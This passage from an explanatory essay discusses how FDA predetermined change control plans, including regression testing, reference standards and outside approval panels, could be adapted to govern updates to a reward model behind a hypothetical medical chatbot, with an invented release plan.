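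Under the testing rules, the manufacturer should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original, to guard against gradual decline. Suppose a version passes if it is at most two percentage points less accurate than the one it is compared with, and each update loses 1.5 points (invented numbers). If the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, four updates in a row would pass and the device would end up six points less accurate. Comparison with the original would stop the second update, which would be three points less accurate than the original.

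If a version fails its tests because of a fault in the planned change, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. A company that departs from its plan can face seizure of its products or a court order. It can't avoid this simply by rewriting the plan, because the FDA expects most changes to a plan to need a new application. The FDA's authorisation letter gives the plan's version number, so everyone can tell which commitments apply.

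The FDA also suggests questions that would suit a reward model. It asks how many clinicians supplied the reference standard (the judgments treated as correct), what their qualifications were and how the manufacturer settled their disagreements. It also asks how the manufacturer will deal with obsolete data and what criteria, if any, it has for going back to an earlier version. Where old patient data is available, the FDA asks whether the manufacturer will rerun it through the new version and tell patients if the results differ meaningfully. The aspirin company could do something similar for users who had asked about aspirin shortly before a correction.

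### Generative AI and the FDA

The FDA has not decided how such plans should work for devices that write text. On 18 August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for comments and proposes no rules. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options for handling changes range from keeping internal documentation to getting authorisation before each change, with predetermined plans in between. Comments were due on 19 October. The next day, Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) still described the paper as early thinking that did not commit the agency to any approach.

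Many medical products are built on another company's general-purpose model. The paper describes a voluntary scheme in which the model's developer could give the FDA a confidential file about the model, and device makers could refer to the file in their own applications without reading it. If the file covered the reward models used in training, the FDA could learn that one had changed even if the device maker did not know.

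Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out a gap that matters even more for reward models. The discussion paper covers how to measure a generative device's performance, but not how a manufacturer should specify what the device is meant to do, and the pass marks should come from that specification. She thinks this question should arguably come before the others. The aspirin company would then decide what a good answer is before deciding how many are enough.

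### What would have to differ for a reward model

The FDA authorises devices that clinicians or patients use, and a reward model is normally a tool for making such a device. A plan for the aspirin company would need to test the reward model's verdicts and then the chatbot trained on them. It would also have to cover the weights given to different reward signals, since OpenAI's experience suggests that changing those weights can matter as much as changing the model.

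A bigger difference is that the standard may change. The FDA asks manufacturers whether the reference standard for an update differs from the one used for the original authorisation. With a reward model, a new standard may be the whole reason for the update. The aspirin company's plan could allow for this by naming the USPSTF as the authority instead of writing its current advice into the plan. The company could then follow a revision within days, because a public body would already have debated the change, and outsiders would only have to check that the company had applied it properly.

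Before comparing the new version with the original, someone would have to remove or relabel the test pairs that the revision affected. The developer should not do this alone, because it could hide a real failure by declaring that the standard had changed.

| Planned change | Test | Who approves the release |
|---|---|---|
| More labels under the same guideline | No subject falls more than two points below the original or the previous version | The company's release team |
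| A quantised copy | The same verdict on at least 99% of clear cases | The company's release team |
| A revision by the USPSTF | Verdicts on the affected pairs match the new advice, and the other subjects pass as above | Two outside physicians |
| New weights for the reward signals | A full comparison of the rewards and of the chatbots trained on them | An outside panel |
| A new preference where the advice leaves the answer open | The panel reads examples of both answers | An outside panel |
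| A return to an earlier version | The earlier version passes on current advice | The manager on duty, who tells the panel |

*An invented plan for the aspirin company, with invented thresholds. Changes to the plan itself would also go to the panel.*

The FDA can refuse a plan and punish a company that ignores one. No public body has that power over reward models in general, so the aspirin company would have to appoint the panel itself and agree, perhaps in its contracts with hospitals, to follow the panel's decisions. A panel that the company pays and can dismiss is weaker than a regulator. It would help if a medical society chose the members and the panel published the reasons for its decisions, including refusals.

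The last row of the plan includes a test because reverting to an earlier version is not always as safe as it was for OpenAI. For example, a reward model from before April 2022 would bring back answer A.
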